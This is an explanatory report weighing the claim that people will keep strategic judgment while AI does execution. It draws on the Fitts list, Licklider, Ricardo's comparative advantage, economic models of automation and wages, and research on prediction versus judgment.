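# Strategic judgment as the last human comparative advantage over AI: the evidence

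## The claim that people will keep the judgment and machines the work

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over the execution of intellectual work, such as writing code or running analyses, while humans keep strategic judgment because their advantage will last longest there. In this report, the "division-of-labor claim" refers to this view. Strategic judgment means deciding what to aim for and where to commit resources when outcomes are uncertain, delayed and affected by what others do. Examples include a company choosing which market to enter and a scientist choosing a problem to spend five years on.

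Employers already recruit based on the claim, and engineers use it to decide where a person must still approve a machine's work. Psychologists made a version of it about air traffic controllers in 1951, long before the machines it now concerns existed.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a language model that can also act. The model proposes a step, such as searching the web or running code, and a second program, called the scaffold, carries out the step and returns the result. This repeats until the model completes the task or stops without completing it. The scaffold supplies tools, runs searches, allows repeated attempts and imposes a procedure. The same model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

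As of December 2026, the best public models, run as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. At least in software, there is now little dispute about the second half of the claim, that machines will do the work.

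### The Fitts list and "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) advised the US government on how people and equipment should share the work of future air traffic control. They considered four designs, ranging from a fully automatic system to one in which people made most of the decisions with the help of better displays. One of the intermediate designs matches the division-of-labor claim in outline. Semi-automatic machinery would do most of the work, and people would perform only the critical functions that call for reasoning, planning and judgment.

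To help designers choose, the group listed what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better. Engineers came to call this the Fitts list.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
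| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning (from cases to a general rule) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors called judgment "nebulous", but they explained it mostly in terms of memory. An experienced controller facing an emergency unlike any earlier one recalls similar cases, including some he has only heard about, and adapts them. Machines in 1951 had memories too, but they were poor at retrieving the right item from a large, long-term store. The group concluded that people who could judge would be needed to the extent that designers could not reduce a job to fixed procedures. They also warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Their argument therefore rested on the machines' poor retrieval. Language models draw on an enormous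 store of written cases and have this limitation to a much lesser degree, so anyone who wants to reserve judgment for people today needs a different reason.

The list survived anyway, and De Winter and Dodou (2011) defended it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function once the machine surpasses the person. They also reported that some critics denied that people and computers have fixed strengths, since each new piece of automation changes what the people around it are good and bad at, often in ways nobody planned. Others pointed out that the list doesn't cover tasks that both can do well. That gap matters now because judgment may be turning into such a task. One way to fill it is the economic idea of comparative advantage, which assigns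 a task to whoever gives up less other work by doing it.

Nine years after the list, Licklider (1960) reached a similar division in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He based it on a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of how he spent the hours he regarded as work. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning he saw as soon as they were finished, and hours converting six experiments to a common measure so that he could compare them in seconds. He also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended more on clerical feasibility than on intellectual capability.

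Licklider proposed giving the clerical work to computers, which would test hypotheses against data, run models and do the routine work between decisions. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and handle the very improbable situations for which no program had a routine. But he said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force problems had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider inferred that this left about 15 years to use the partnership between people and computers, but said it might be 10 or 500.

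### The claim in its current form

The fashionable word for what people will keep is now "taste". *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects statements of this idea from technology executives. Paul Graham, a cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, predicted that when anyone can make anything, what people choose to make will set them apart. Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, said that building had become easy and knowing what to build was the hard part. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill".

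People use the word "taste" for different abilities, and not all of them are strategic. Axios' *AI's taste test* reported that the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI lacks the taste to pick the best companies, which is a strategic judgment. In the same month, the AI developer Anthropic advertised a model as "more tasteful", meaning that it produced better-looking interfaces, slides and documents. A model could get much better at visual design without getting any better at picking companies. Another investor, Hunter Walk, told Axios that the word had lost all meaning.

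Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) make a more careful version of the claim in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*. They separate information, analysis, expertise and judgment, where judgment determines which analysis should guide action. They argue that AI increasingly excels at the first two, while people remain responsible for the others. In their example, a student uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The recommendation is logical and well supported but would fail because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust. One could reply that the AI lacked these local facts and might have done better with them. Turekian and his co-authors would presumably answer that knowing which facts to ask for is the judgment. Much of the disagreement about AI and context is about this point, which a single anecdote cannot settle.

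In *Taste and the End of Scarcity*, the public health researcher Ellison Carter makes the best argument that judgment will gain in value. Carter argues that solutions to technical problems used to be so hard to produce that people took whatever worked. With few options, skill at choosing hardly mattered. Once a computer can produce many workable solutions in an afternoon, the constraint moves to selecting among them, and then to deciding which question deserves a solution. Licklider's graphs fit this well. If plotting had taken no effort, choosing what to plot would have been most of the job. But the argument does not establish that people will do the choosing, because if AI becomes good at framing questions, good questions will become easy to produce too.

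The most plausible reason to expect AI to find judgment hard is the way models are trained. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well when a computer can check success automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Success is similarly hard to define or slow to confirm in nearly all strategic decisions.

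People who build AI also make this claim, though usually only for the present. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They consistently said that they kept high-level and strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organization, but many called the boundary a "moving target". In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a leader of the team that builds the coding agent Claude Code wants lawyers to weigh legal risk, security experts to check sensitive code, and product managers and designers to supply product sense, but adds that the next model might change what people are needed for. Anthropic's mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself* calls research taste (skill at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust) a human advantage "for now".

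One version of the claim does not depend on people having better judgment than AI. At Davos in January 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that people would go on deciding what should happen in the world, and Fortune (2024) noted that his reason was not necessarily that human judgment is superior. His later statements mix this idea with claims about human ability. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* contrasts his remark in November 2025 that OpenAI should be ashamed not to be the first big company with an AI chief executive with his view the following July that nobody wants one. He now said that the world wants to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions, and that AIs struggle with a kind of judgment people are very good at. The claim about judgment would become false if models improved enough, but the world could still want a person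 to be responsible. As The Next Web observed, the message that people remain irreplaceable also suits Altman, who sells AI.

### The case that the advantage is temporary

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, denies the claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying, "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it."

Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, compares taste to "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to a model. He recalls that two years earlier journalists had declared it the durable profession of the future, but then models became good enough that the wording mattered much less. He thinks "taste" is going the same way, because many people use it to mean whatever AI cannot yet do, and that advantage is permanent only because its definition changes as AI improves. Su grants that somebody with the taste of Steve Jobs would gain enormously from AI. But he argues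 that nearly everyone believes they have such taste and almost nobody does, so for most workers the comparison that matters is between AI and an ordinary professional.

That last point needs no theory about AI, and it is the stronger half of his essay.

The analogy with prompt engineering is weaker. It shows that people make such predictions carelessly. But Su himself faults the forecasters for extending a trend to infinity, and a confident prediction that AI will take over matters of taste next also extends a trend.

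The blog essay *Taste Is Not a Moat* argues that people erode their advantage in taste by using it to direct AI. Its writer used to design software while AI coded it, and within months the model was handling both. The essay compares taste to alpha, an investor's return above the market's, which shrinks as others copy the strategy. To direct an AI, people have to put their preferences into words. A marketer reviews twenty drafts, says what is wrong with three of them, and turns the complaint into a rule for the next hundred. People click on and imitate the drafts that succeed, later models train on the results, and the quality anyone can get from AI by default rises. The writer still thinks taste is becoming the main thing organizations pay people for, so the disagreement with the division-of-labor claim is about how long the advantage lasts.

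This mechanism needs plentiful feedback. Advertisements produce clicks within hours, whereas a company may make one large acquisition in a decade and never learn how the alternative would have turned out. This scarcity supports the training argument for the claim that people will keep the judgment. But executives also learn from only a handful of noisy outcomes, so scarce feedback protects the human advantage only if people learn more from such outcomes than models do, or have relevant experience that models cannot get.

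### Five premises

The division-of-labor claim combines five premises, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

1. **Strategic judgment is separable from prediction and execution.** Turekian and colleagues assume this when they place judgment above analysis. It fails if deciding well is mostly a matter of predicting well, or if people can judge only what they have practiced doing. The same writers worry about the second possibility, since junior staff have traditionally acquired judgment by doing the analysis that AI now does.
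2. **AI is worse at it than skilled people.** This is a statement about the present, and the choice of comparison matters. An AI could lose to the best investors and still beat most of the people who make investment decisions.
3. **That gap will close last.** The difficulty of training on slow, ill-defined outcomes supports this premise. Shumer and *Taste Is Not a Moat* dispute it.
4. **People will therefore specialize in it.** Deseret News (2025) drew this conclusion from Anthropic's experience, expecting a future in which American workers are mainly called upon to judge. It requires enough demand for judgment to occupy them, and enough people who are good at it, which Su doubts.
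5. **Decisions are better or safer with a person at that point.** This is the usual justification for keeping a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must make, approve or be able to stop a decision.

The fourth premise could hold even if the second and third were both false, because what people specialize in depends on what else the machines could be doing. The fifth could also hold, if a weaker judge still catches errors that a stronger one misses. But human skill does not guarantee the fifth. Fitts and colleagues thought people made poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have already been following the situation. In 1951 they advised that machines should, in general, monitor people.

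## Comparative advantage and absolute advantage

The fourth premise is a prediction that people will specialize in strategic judgment. In economics, being better at a task is neither necessary nor sufficient for specializing in it, yet people usually defend the premise by saying that humans will be better at judgment than AI.

A worker has an absolute advantage in a task if they do it better or faster than another worker. They have a comparative advantage in it if they give up less other output to do it than the other worker would, even if the other worker is better at the task. Economists call the forgone output the opportunity cost.

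### Ricardo's principle

David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in 1817 with an example about trade, in a chapter now online as Econlib's *On Foreign Trade*. England needs 100 men working for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But the 90 Portuguese who make the cloth could instead make 1.125 times that quantity of wine (90/80), while the 100 English could make only 0.83 times as much (100/120). England therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth, because it gives up less wine to make it. Portugal gains by importing cloth from England, even though it could make the same cloth with less labor than England uses.

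In a note to the chapter, Ricardo applied the idea to two men who make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a third in shoes and by a fifth in hats. Ricardo concluded that both men gain if the better one makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. The second man is worse at making hats too, but he is less far behind in hats than in shoes.

People can't run out of comparative advantage, because even if AI were better at everything, people would still be less far behind at some tasks than at others. So when someone calls judgment the "last comparative advantage" of humans, they usually mean the last absolute advantage, the last thing people will do better than AI. Marc Andreessen's view that AI lacks the taste to pick the best companies is one such claim.

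Confusing comparative advantage with absolute advantage matters because the fourth premise could be true even if AI surpassed people at strategy, and could be false even if people were still slightly better at it. For example, if AI became nearly as good as people at choosing investments while robots remained clumsy, many people's comparative advantage would be in repairing pipes.

Ricardo also stated that his result depends on capital and labor staying in their home country. He thought consumers in both countries would be better off if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth, with English capital and labor moving there. But owners disliked sending their capital abroad, so England kept its cloth industry.

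### What a decision costs

In a hypothetical example of how the principle applies to judgment, an AI can do 100 units of execution or make 2 decisions in an hour, and a person can do 1 unit or make 1 decision.

| | Execution per hour | Decisions per hour | Execution given up per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 2 | 50 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 1 | 1 unit |

The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks, but the person has the comparative advantage in deciding. If the AI makes a decision, it gives up 50 units of execution and frees an hour of the person's time, in which the person can execute 1 unit. The net loss is 49 units, so the person should decide.

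This argument doesn't require humans to be better than AI at anything, but it assumes all decisions are equally good. Suppose instead that each decision directs 1,000 units of work, which are useful only if the decision is right, and that the AI is right 70 percent of the time and the person 60 percent. The AI's decision yields 700 useful units on average and the person's yields 600. Letting the AI decide gains 100 units and loses a net 49, so the AI should decide.

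In general, the AI should decide whenever its lead in accuracy, multiplied by the amount of work the decision directs, exceeds 49 units. For a decision that directs 100 units, the break-even lead is 49 percentage points, so the person would keep nearly all such decisions. The break-even lead falls to 4.9 points at 1,000 units and to about a twentieth of a point at 100,000. The opportunity-cost argument for leaving a decision to the less accurate party therefore weakens as the decision directs more work.

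Strategic decisions commit a lot of resources, so the decider's accuracy matters far more than the value of their time. If a person is even slightly more accurate than the AI, the person should make the largest decisions, however valuable their time is. Using "comparative advantage" loosely therefore does less harm here than one might expect, because absolute advantage in accuracy is nearly enough to determine who should make large decisions.

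The example also assumes that the AI has other work to do while the person thinks. If it has to wait for the decision, it loses 100 units of work in an hour, twice what it would give up by deciding for itself. And the example assumes that there are enough people to direct all the AIs. One decision an hour directs 1,000 units of work, enough to occupy ten AIs. If there are twenty AIs for each person, ten of them sit idle, and an idle AI can make decisions without giving up other work. One AI that did nothing but decide could direct twenty others.

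### Scarce compute

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known defense of human work based on Ricardo's principle. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because AI, unlike people, needs compute (processing power), which is always limited.

In his example, an AI using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. With the same compute, the AI could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the human works as the doctor and the AI as the engineer, they produce $2,200 in total. If they swapped jobs, they would produce less than $1,200, because the human produces less than $200 in any other job. The human therefore sees the patient, even though the AI would produce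 five times as much value as a doctor.

Many technologists replied that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for it, so the opportunity cost of compute keeps rising. That is plausible as long as valuable uses keep growing faster than the supply of compute, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage, which doesn't determine how many uses there will be.

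The more serious problem is the one Ricardo noticed. Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people, and energy isn't one, since people need it too. He notes that horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers fell because the land for stables and the human effort needed to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere. If AI's owners could turn ever more energy into compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith thinks chips are a separate constraint, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible, and he favored laws to stop data centers from taking too much land and energy.

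Steve Newman, a blogger on AI, wrote to Smith four days after the original essay appeared and published their exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. On Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, a reader suggested that people would stay employed handling the endless unusual cases in real work. Newman replied that an AI better at every task would already handle those cases. The reader had switched from comparative to absolute advantage, as defenders of human judgment often do. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, another critic, Barnett (2025), accepts that automation and average wages have risen together for two centuries, but argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, could break the pattern. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because the task in which people have a comparative advantage may pay too little to cover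 their food.

Some economists apply the scarce-compute argument directly to judgment. According to an Econlib article on AI and comparative advantage, a radiologist should keep deciding whether an abnormality warrants treatment, because the compute needed for that decision could instead be used to diagnose thousands of other scans. Like the first half of the worked example, this argument leaves out differences in quality. It holds if the radiologist decides about as well as the AI would. If the AI were noticeably better, the harm to patients from worse decisions would have to be weighed against the benefit of the additional scans.

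Smith's reasoning may instead favor using AI for strategic judgment. If compute is scarce, its owners will use it where it is worth most. In his example that is engineering, but a decision that directs a whole engineering program could be worth more than any hour of work within it. Owners would then use AI for the big decisions, if that led to better ones, and leave the small ones to people.

### Bottlenecks and O-rings

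Another argument is that people's judgment will become more valuable because machines do everything else well. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on a theory that the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes jobs in which one bad step ruins the whole product, so the quality of the steps multiplies instead of adding up.

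*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026), from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, describes a model in which a worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among several tasks, and the quality of each depends on the hours spent on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

Suppose a job consists of executing and judging, the quality of each equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who splits eight hours evenly produces 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine executes at the same quality of 4, the worker can spend all eight hours judging, and output doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. If the machine executes only half as well as the worker did, output stays at 2 × 8 = 16, so a somewhat worse machine can still help if it is cheap. If the machine executes at quality 40, output is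 40 × 8 = 320, and each extra unit of quality in judging adds 40.

Gans and Goldfarb's paper is the best economic support for the division-of-labor claim. They conclude that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation because it raises the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks. They also think that common measures of jobs' exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace, since those measures treat tasks as independent. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, cites it as another reason to think labor's share of income won't collapse.

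However, because judgment multiplies execution, better execution also increases the gain from replacing the worker. If a machine executes at quality 40, replacing a worker who judges at quality 8 with a machine that judges at quality 9 adds 40 units of output. The essay on Imas's newsletter adds that an employer gains most from automating the last human task in a job, because it saves the whole wage only when no tasks are left for the worker. Spending $10 million to automate one task out of twenty leaves the worker on the payroll, while spending it on the last remaining task eliminates the job. A reader commented under the essay that such workers should expect their value to keep rising and then suddenly disappear.

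According to the essay, truck drivers are in more danger from AI than management consultants because a long-haul driver mainly drives, while a consultant does seven or eight things, of which strategic reasoning is only one. On this reasoning, breadth protects the consultant, but the claimed division of labor would remove it. If AI did all the research, analysis and slides and the consultant only judged, the consultant's job would be as narrow as the driver's.

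Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs either. When prices fall, firms hire if customers buy much more, but otherwise they need fewer people to make what they can sell. Companies may want more analyses when analyses become cheap, but a company has only one overall strategy and seems unlikely to buy several because the price fell.

How judgment fits into jobs also depends on how hard it is to hand work from one person to another. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) models a labor market in which a job's wage reflects its most expert task. Giving an expert easy tasks wastes expensive time, but splitting the work means the next person must reconstruct what the last one did. Automation tends to split a job if the machine has a standard interface, and to widen it if operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of context. So a person whose judgment depends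 on details of the work may keep a broad job, while one who can judge from a standard summary may end up in a narrow one.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which comparative advantage does not always determine who does each step of a job. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps in a chain, with the person checking only the report. Even if the person has the comparative advantage in finding data, giving that step back to them adds human work or another check. If AI is reliable enough at finding data, keeping that step in the chain takes less human work overall.

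Demirer and colleagues also found that people tend to give AI adjacent steps, and that a step is more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI also does the neighboring steps. Both findings fit the model, though the order of the steps in each occupation came from a language model. In their example, people still choose the question, which happens before the chain starts. But a person who checks only the final report no longer makes the many smaller judgments involved in finding data and building an analysis, such as which source to trust.

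### When AI can do everything

The bottleneck argument applies while some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages as those tasks run out. Their model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines take over progressively harder ones. Because tasks complement one another, automation at first makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also pushes displaced workers into that work. If automation outpaces investment in machines and other capital, wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still require people. After the collapse, an hour of human labor earns only what a machine doing the same work would.

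They simulated four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise indefinitely.
- **AGI in 20 years:** wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
- **AGI in 5 years:** wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks:** wages collapse, but start rising again around year nine, once capital has caught up.

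In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with no upper limit on how hard tasks can be, their formula and parameter values imply that wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than about 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. This generous limit depends on capital being able to grow freely. When they added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of output, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual.

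If strategic judgment is in the tail, the fourth premise could come true and still be bad for most people, because everyone else would be trying to get into the same work. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars could earn ever more while automation devalues the labor of the majority. On judgment, Su similarly suspects that very few people have the taste of Steve Jobs.

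In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will become able to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute will keep growing without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. His tentative list of bottlenecks includes decision making, science and energy production. His examples of supplementary work include judicial work, design and hospitality.

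Restrepo proves that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. He explains that if people alone did some of this work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything AI did kept growing, and the fixed part would hold back the whole economy. The idle AIs in the worked example show the same problem on a small scale. Although Ricardo had each party specialize, Restrepo adds that the theory never required both to do so, because a large enough country makes both goods.

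In Restrepo's model, people doing work that AI also does earn the value of the compute they save. In the worked example, the AI executes 100 times as fast as a person. A person who decides as well as the AI saves it half an hour per decision, so an hour of the person's deciding is worth 50 units of execution, compared with 1 for an hour of executing. The value of the person's deciding falls as the AI becomes more accurate than the person, and reaches 1 when the accuracy gap is 4.9 points. Beyond that gap, the person earns more by executing, despite being much slower at it than the AI.

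Wages stay positive in this model, and if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages are at least as high as in an economy without AI. But labor's share of income approaches zero as compute grows. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) call the predictions "striking" and praise the economic definition of AGI that makes them possible. The predictions concern a distant limit, since by the estimates Restrepo cites, all the world's computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains in raw operations per second.

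Restrepo and the bottleneck theorists can reach different conclusions about labor's share without contradicting each other because they make different assumptions. Gans and Goldfarb's result on rising incomes applies to an economy in which people still do some essential tasks, while Restrepo assumes that eventually no essential task will require people. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for any shortcoming of AI. That is more plausible for increasing the number of patients treated than for choosing between two markets, where more compute helps only if it leads to a better choice.

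Restrepo's model also bears on the third premise, that judgment will be the last gap to close. If a shortage of compute limits automation, AI first takes over the work within each skill that needs the least compute, and wages adjust gradually. Judgment would then be automated late if reproducing it takes a lot of compute. If the obstacle is instead that nobody knows how to make AI do the task, the order of automation depends on when researchers find out how, and wages can drop suddenly. The training problem described earlier, that success in strategy is slow and hard to measure, is an obstacle of the second kind.

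People could also reserve some judgments for themselves even after AI can make them. Korinek and Suh show that if a society reserves enough jobs for people, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. Their examples include judges and lawmakers. A company that reserved its investment decisions for people would compete with companies that did not. If its people were less accurate than the AI, its losses would grow with the amount of money each decision directed.

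## What strategic judgment consists of, and how well people do it

The first premise of the division-of-labor claim is that strategic judgment can be separated from prediction and execution. This is truer of some parts of a strategic decision than of others. For example, the director of a small biology laboratory with three researchers and a fixed budget might be planning the next quarter. Her lab could refine a method that already works, or it could try a new approach that would be far more useful if it worked.

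### Six parts of one decision

The director has to predict events she does not control, such as whether the funder will renew her grant in the spring. She also has to predict the effects of her own actions, such as whether two of the three researchers would have a working version in three months if they switched to the new approach. Predictions of this second kind are harder to learn from, because she will see the result only of the option she takes. If she refines the old method, nobody will find out what the new approach would have produced that quarter.

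She also has opponents. If she publishes early results, a rival lab may drop the topic or double its effort, and the rival is also trying to guess what she will do. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, explains why past data are a poor guide when opponents adapt. Once a bank adopts a new algorithm for detecting fraud, fraudsters change their applications, so the algorithm encounters behavior that was not in its training data.

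Each quarter's plan is also part of a longer one, in which the director allocates resources over years. The director has to decide how much money to hold back, when to give up on a failing project, and whether to train a student who will slow the lab down now but strengthen it later. Even if each choice is sensible on its own, the lab can end up with five half-finished projects.

Somebody had to choose the problem before any of this. The director already had the old method and the new approach on her list, but the best use of the quarter may be a question that nobody in the lab has raised. She also has to decide whether the lab exists mainly to cure a disease, to publish or to train scientists. When those aims conflict, she can't determine which matters more by learning more about proteins or rivals.

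### Prediction and payoffs

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have worked out the most precise argument that judgment is separate from prediction. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) put it in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes and judgment assigns values to them. They had turned this distinction into a model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018). A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. A machine predicts the state, and the person works out what each action would be worth in it. With invented numbers, the director's choice looks like this:

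| | The new approach can work | The new approach can't work |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the old method | 10 | 10 |
| Try the new approach | 16 | 0 |

If the two states are equally likely, trying the new approach is worth 8 on average, so she refines the old method and gets 10. Suppose a machine can predict with certainty which state she is in. She then tries the new approach when it can work and refines the old method when it can't, and gets 13 on average. Better prediction leads her to choose the risky action more often.

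The numbers in the table are only her first estimates, and judgment in this model means finding out where they are wrong. The new approach might have a hidden opportunity, such as a second use, that raises the 16 to 24, or a hidden drawback, such as a patent that would stop other labs from adopting it, that lowers the 16 to 8. Without the machine, only finding the opportunity can change her decision, because it raises the new approach's average value to 12, which beats 10. If she found the drawback, she would still refine the old method. Once she knows from the machine that the new approach can work, she plans to try it, and only finding the drawback can change her decision.

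Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better prediction makes skill at noticing hidden costs more valuable and skill at noticing hidden opportunities less valuable. This is narrower than the usual claim that AI makes judgment more valuable. If they are right, AI is likely to reduce the value of an executive's talent for seeing promise that others miss.

They also consider a person responsible for many decisions. The more of them she checks, the less well she judges each one. She does best to check only those with large hidden costs or opportunities and follow the machine's prediction on the rest, including some she would have decided better herself. For example, the director might check every choice of project and no orders for supplies.

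In 2018, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote that judgment was, for the moment, uniquely human. They have since changed their position. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they divide judgment into opportunity judgment, which is recognizing that something is worth starting or improving, and payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do in a given state. Opportunity judgment is close to choosing the problem, and in their newer model cognitive tools always make it more valuable. But they add that generative AI supplies aspects of both kinds of judgment.

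They also have less evidence than when they published. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* used two studies to explain how AI affects inequality. In one, an AI tool raised the productivity of call center staff by 14 percent on average and that of novices and less skilled staff by 34 percent, while the most skilled gained little. Agrawal and colleagues think the tool replaced skill at predicting the best reply to a customer. In the other, AI greatly increased the output of the best scientists, supposedly because they were better at judging which of its suggestions to pursue. But according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university reviewed the second paper after concerns about its integrity and concluded that it should be withdrawn from public discourse. Without that paper, the article still has evidence that AI can replace skill at prediction but no evidence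 that AI rewards judgment.

### Whether a machine can learn the payoffs

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman heard an early version of the argument at a 2017 conference and replied in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019) that he saw no reason to reserve the evaluation of outcomes for humans. People are noisy, meaning they respond differently to the same case on different occasions. He argued that a program that observed a person's choices could learn what she values and apply those values without the noise, so it would choose better for her than she does.

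Kahneman was referring to a finding that he and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert intuition, describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments, then compared the two on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

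Goldberg's patients had independent diagnoses, so the clinicians' errors could be measured against a right answer. Kahneman's proposal works only if the director's inconsistent choices are noise around a stable set of values. Some will be, but others will reflect a change of mind that she had good reasons for, and a program that averages her past choices would undo that change. The program would also reproduce any mistake she makes consistently.

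Agrawal and colleagues conceded much of this. They pointed out that each time a person overrules the machine because of a hidden drawback, the machine gains an example, and with enough examples prediction can replace judgment. They named three limits: some events are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some data from the machine, and workers may sabotage the training of their replacement. Rarity matters most for strategy, since a director who plans every quarter makes only 40 plans in a decade. But it is a weaker limit now than it was in 2018, because a language model doesn't have to learn from her record alone. Its training text includes many people's explanations of what they chose and why.

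A university example in Prat's comment shows how the word "payoff" can conflate predictions with values. An admissions office can train an algorithm to predict applicants' grades. But nobody knows how admitting people with high grades affects the university in the long run, which depends on whether they become successful and ethical alumni who add to its reputation and finances. Prat counts this as judgment, and thinks AI can't answer it. Yet most of what is missing is a prediction, several decades ahead, of what such students will do and how that will affect the university. The only question about values is how much the university should care about reputation, money or ethics.

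The first premise therefore holds for setting goals, and the question of who should set them belongs in the discussion of keeping people in the loop. In the other five parts, deciding well is largely a matter of predicting well, under worse conditions than a weather forecaster faces. Separating judgment from execution is also doubtful, because the director's sense of whether three months is long enough probably comes from years of running such experiments.

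### How accurate expert predictions are

If so much of strategic judgment is prediction, people's record at prediction is part of the human baseline that AI has to beat. The psychologist Paul Meehl assembled the first large body of evidence in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as academic success and violence. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only some of the information the clinicians had.

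Later researchers called these the clinical and the mechanical method. In the clinical method, a person thinks the data over informally, sometimes in discussion with colleagues (Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, combines the data. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and found the mechanical method about 10 percent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the mechanical method did better than the clinicians in 63 of the studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8.

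The formulas were more accurate than the clinicians mainly because they were consistent. They also used weak cues that people tend to miss. The formulas were still often wrong, and these studies contain no striking cases of clinicians overlooking a strong cue.

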